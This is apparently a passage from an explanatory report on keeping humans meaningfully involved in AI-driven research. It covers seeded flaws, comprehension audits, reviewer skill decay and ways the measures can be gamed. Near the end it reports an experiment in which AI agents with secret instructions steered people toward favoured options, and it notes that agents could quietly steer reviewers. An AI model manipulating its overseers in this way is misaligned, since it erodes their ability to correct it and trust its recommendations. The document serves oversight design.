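A threshold for human involvement could work the same way. A company might commit in advance to halving the number of proposals agents may submit if reviewers reject fewer than 80% of seeded flaws in a quarter. The limit would stay in place until the rate recovers. The company would have to use its judgement to set the number, but choosing it beforehand makes a bad result harder to explain away.

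### Comprehension audits

Bodkin and colleagues propose a threshold based on whether people understand the work they are responsible for. In a comprehension audit, independent auditors choose a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to how a model is trained, and study it without telling the team responsible. They then call the team to a meeting at short notice. For up to about 90 minutes, the team explains what the work does, why they designed it that way and how it can fail. The team may use AI tools to find and display material but not to answer questions.

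At least one team member must be able to answer questions about every important aspect of the work. The auditors expect thorough knowledge of the design, the code's behaviour and the team's process, and reasonable familiarity with the results. They don't expect anyone to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, since nobody in the field fully can. They also look for evidence that the team understood the work when they approved it.

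The result is a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. After a failure, the company must pause the release of any system that depends on the work until the team corrects the problem. Repeated failures suspend the whole unit's authority to release anything. Teams can appeal, and the company may not discipline individuals for a poor result.

Sampling keeps the number of audits manageable. If a share f of all work would fail and the auditors pick n pieces at random, then

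chance of finding at least one failure = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If a quarter of a company's work would fail an audit, 17 audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If 5% would fail, 17 audits have a 58% chance, and it takes 90 audits to reach 99%. Seventeen passes in a row therefore don't show that understanding is good throughout the company, because a failure rate of up to about 16% could plausibly produce them.

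Bodkin and colleagues examined code changes in public AI projects from 224 organisations to show why counting reviews isn't enough. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of changes with no detectable AI use, the same share as in early 2024. But by June 2026, reviewers' comments per line had fallen to 46% of their early 2024 level, and to 36% for changes with detectable AI use. Regular contributors typically submitted nearly three times as much code as before, so reviewers may be writing just as many comments but spreading them over far more lines. Cleaner code would also attract fewer comments, so the data suggest, but don't prove, that reviewers are giving code less attention.

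No company has yet tried comprehension audits, and their grading rules are untested. They also measure understanding rather than the ability to catch errors, which seeded flaws test. A team that fully understands an agent's plan can still approve whatever the agent recommends, and a reviewer can catch an error in a report without knowing how the agent produced it.

### Whether people can still answer well

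Asking a person helps only if the person can answer well. Suppose an agent guesses right 90% of the time, a wrong choice takes 1,000 minutes to fix, and a question takes five minutes. If the manager is right 95% of the time, asking her and following her answer saves 45 minutes on average. If her accuracy drops to 85% because she no longer does such work herself, asking loses 55 minutes on average. By the ask-or-guess inequality, the agent should then stop asking, even though it hasn't improved. Fewer questions would give her even less practice. A company that sees a warranted decline in questions should therefore check whether it comes from better agents or from people losing their skills.

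Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that this deterioration is a general danger. Their position paper reviews other people's research and presents no new data. It describes how repeated approval requests lead users to stop paying attention to what they approve, and how people who leave work to a machine lose the skills they need to correct it. The paper draws on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 observation that the more a system does, the less prepared its operator is to step in when it fails, which she called an irony of automation. Mitchell and colleagues want developers to slow users down at important points, and employers to rotate overseers and preserve their skills.

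*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports on interviews with 12 regular users of AI and an experiment with 36 programmers. Interviewees described approving agents' work without examining it, and some only realised they were doing this after something went wrong. One said their coding skills were getting rusty because AI generated everything.

In the experiment, each programmer completed six short tasks with a coding agent. In two of them, the agent's code contained an error that the automatic checks didn't catch. The researchers had warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions, yet participants fixed only 28 of 71 such errors. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed the error, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. A sign-off form that asks reviewers how sure they are would therefore be a poor safeguard. Time spent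 was more informative, since participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the error and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it.

Programming skill also seemed to matter. Beginners in Python fixed 17% of the hidden errors, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, so the exact rates are uncertain. But if the pattern holds, practice with agents doesn't make up for being weak at programming, and Mitchell and colleagues expect people to lose their programming skills.

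Seeing a failure may make people more attentive, though perhaps only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden errors when the previous task had failed visibly, but only one of 11 when a correct task came between the visible failure and the hidden error. If this result holds up in larger samples, telling a company's reviewers that they missed a seeded flaw probably won't keep them alert for long.

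The experiment measured lapses within one session, so it can't show whether skills decline over months. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin in which developers who used AI while learning a new programming library became worse at understanding, reading and debugging the code. Those developers were learning a new skill, and experienced reviewers may keep an old one for longer. To find out, a company could test the same reviewers on comparable seeded flaws every six months.

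### Objections to measuring involvement

These measures take up the time of people who are already a bottleneck. Reviewing 50 seeded proposals at half an hour each takes 25 hours. Seventeen audits, with three contributors each, take about 77 hours in total, plus the auditors' preparation, which probably takes longer. A large AI company can spare the time, but a small firm might reasonably limit itself to a list of reserved decisions and a few seeded flaws. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies begin with permission lists, the survey of major decisions and records of researchers' time, because retrospectives take the most effort.

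Companies and their staff could also game the results. A company might plant flaws that are easy to spot, reserve for humans only decisions that agents never face, or split a large training run into smaller ones that need no approval. Teams might prepare specially for an audit. Outsiders can make this harder by writing the planted flaws themselves, choosing audits at random and giving little notice, but they depend on the company for access. Pistillo and colleagues call an assessment of AI-driven research at Anthropic the most extensive independent one so far, yet most of the decisive evidence was redacted, and a planned check on computing power for safety work was dropped midway.

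Some secrecy is reasonable. Chan and colleagues rate the survey of high-stakes decisions as highly sensitive because it could reveal a company's strategy. A detailed permission list could also help an attacker. They suggest giving such information only to auditors or government officials, or publishing totals for the whole industry. But totals can hide lines of research that AI leads entirely. For example, if Claude led every task in two out of ten equally large lines of research and 7.5% of the tasks in the other eight, it would lead 26% of the work overall. Pistillo and colleagues therefore want companies to identify any line of research in which AI leads every task. A company could give that breakdown to a regulator in confidence.

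The most serious objection is that people may approve reserved decisions as a formality. Pistillo and colleagues cite an experiment by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin in which people chose the option their AI agent had secret instructions to favour 86% of the time. People would have chosen some of those options anyway, so the figure doesn't show how often the agents changed people's minds. Seeded flaws would expose reviewers who approve everything, but not an agent that steers people between two defensible options. For a sample of decisions, a company could have reviewers write down their own choice before they see the agent's recommendation, then count how often they switch to it and check whether switching improves the decision.
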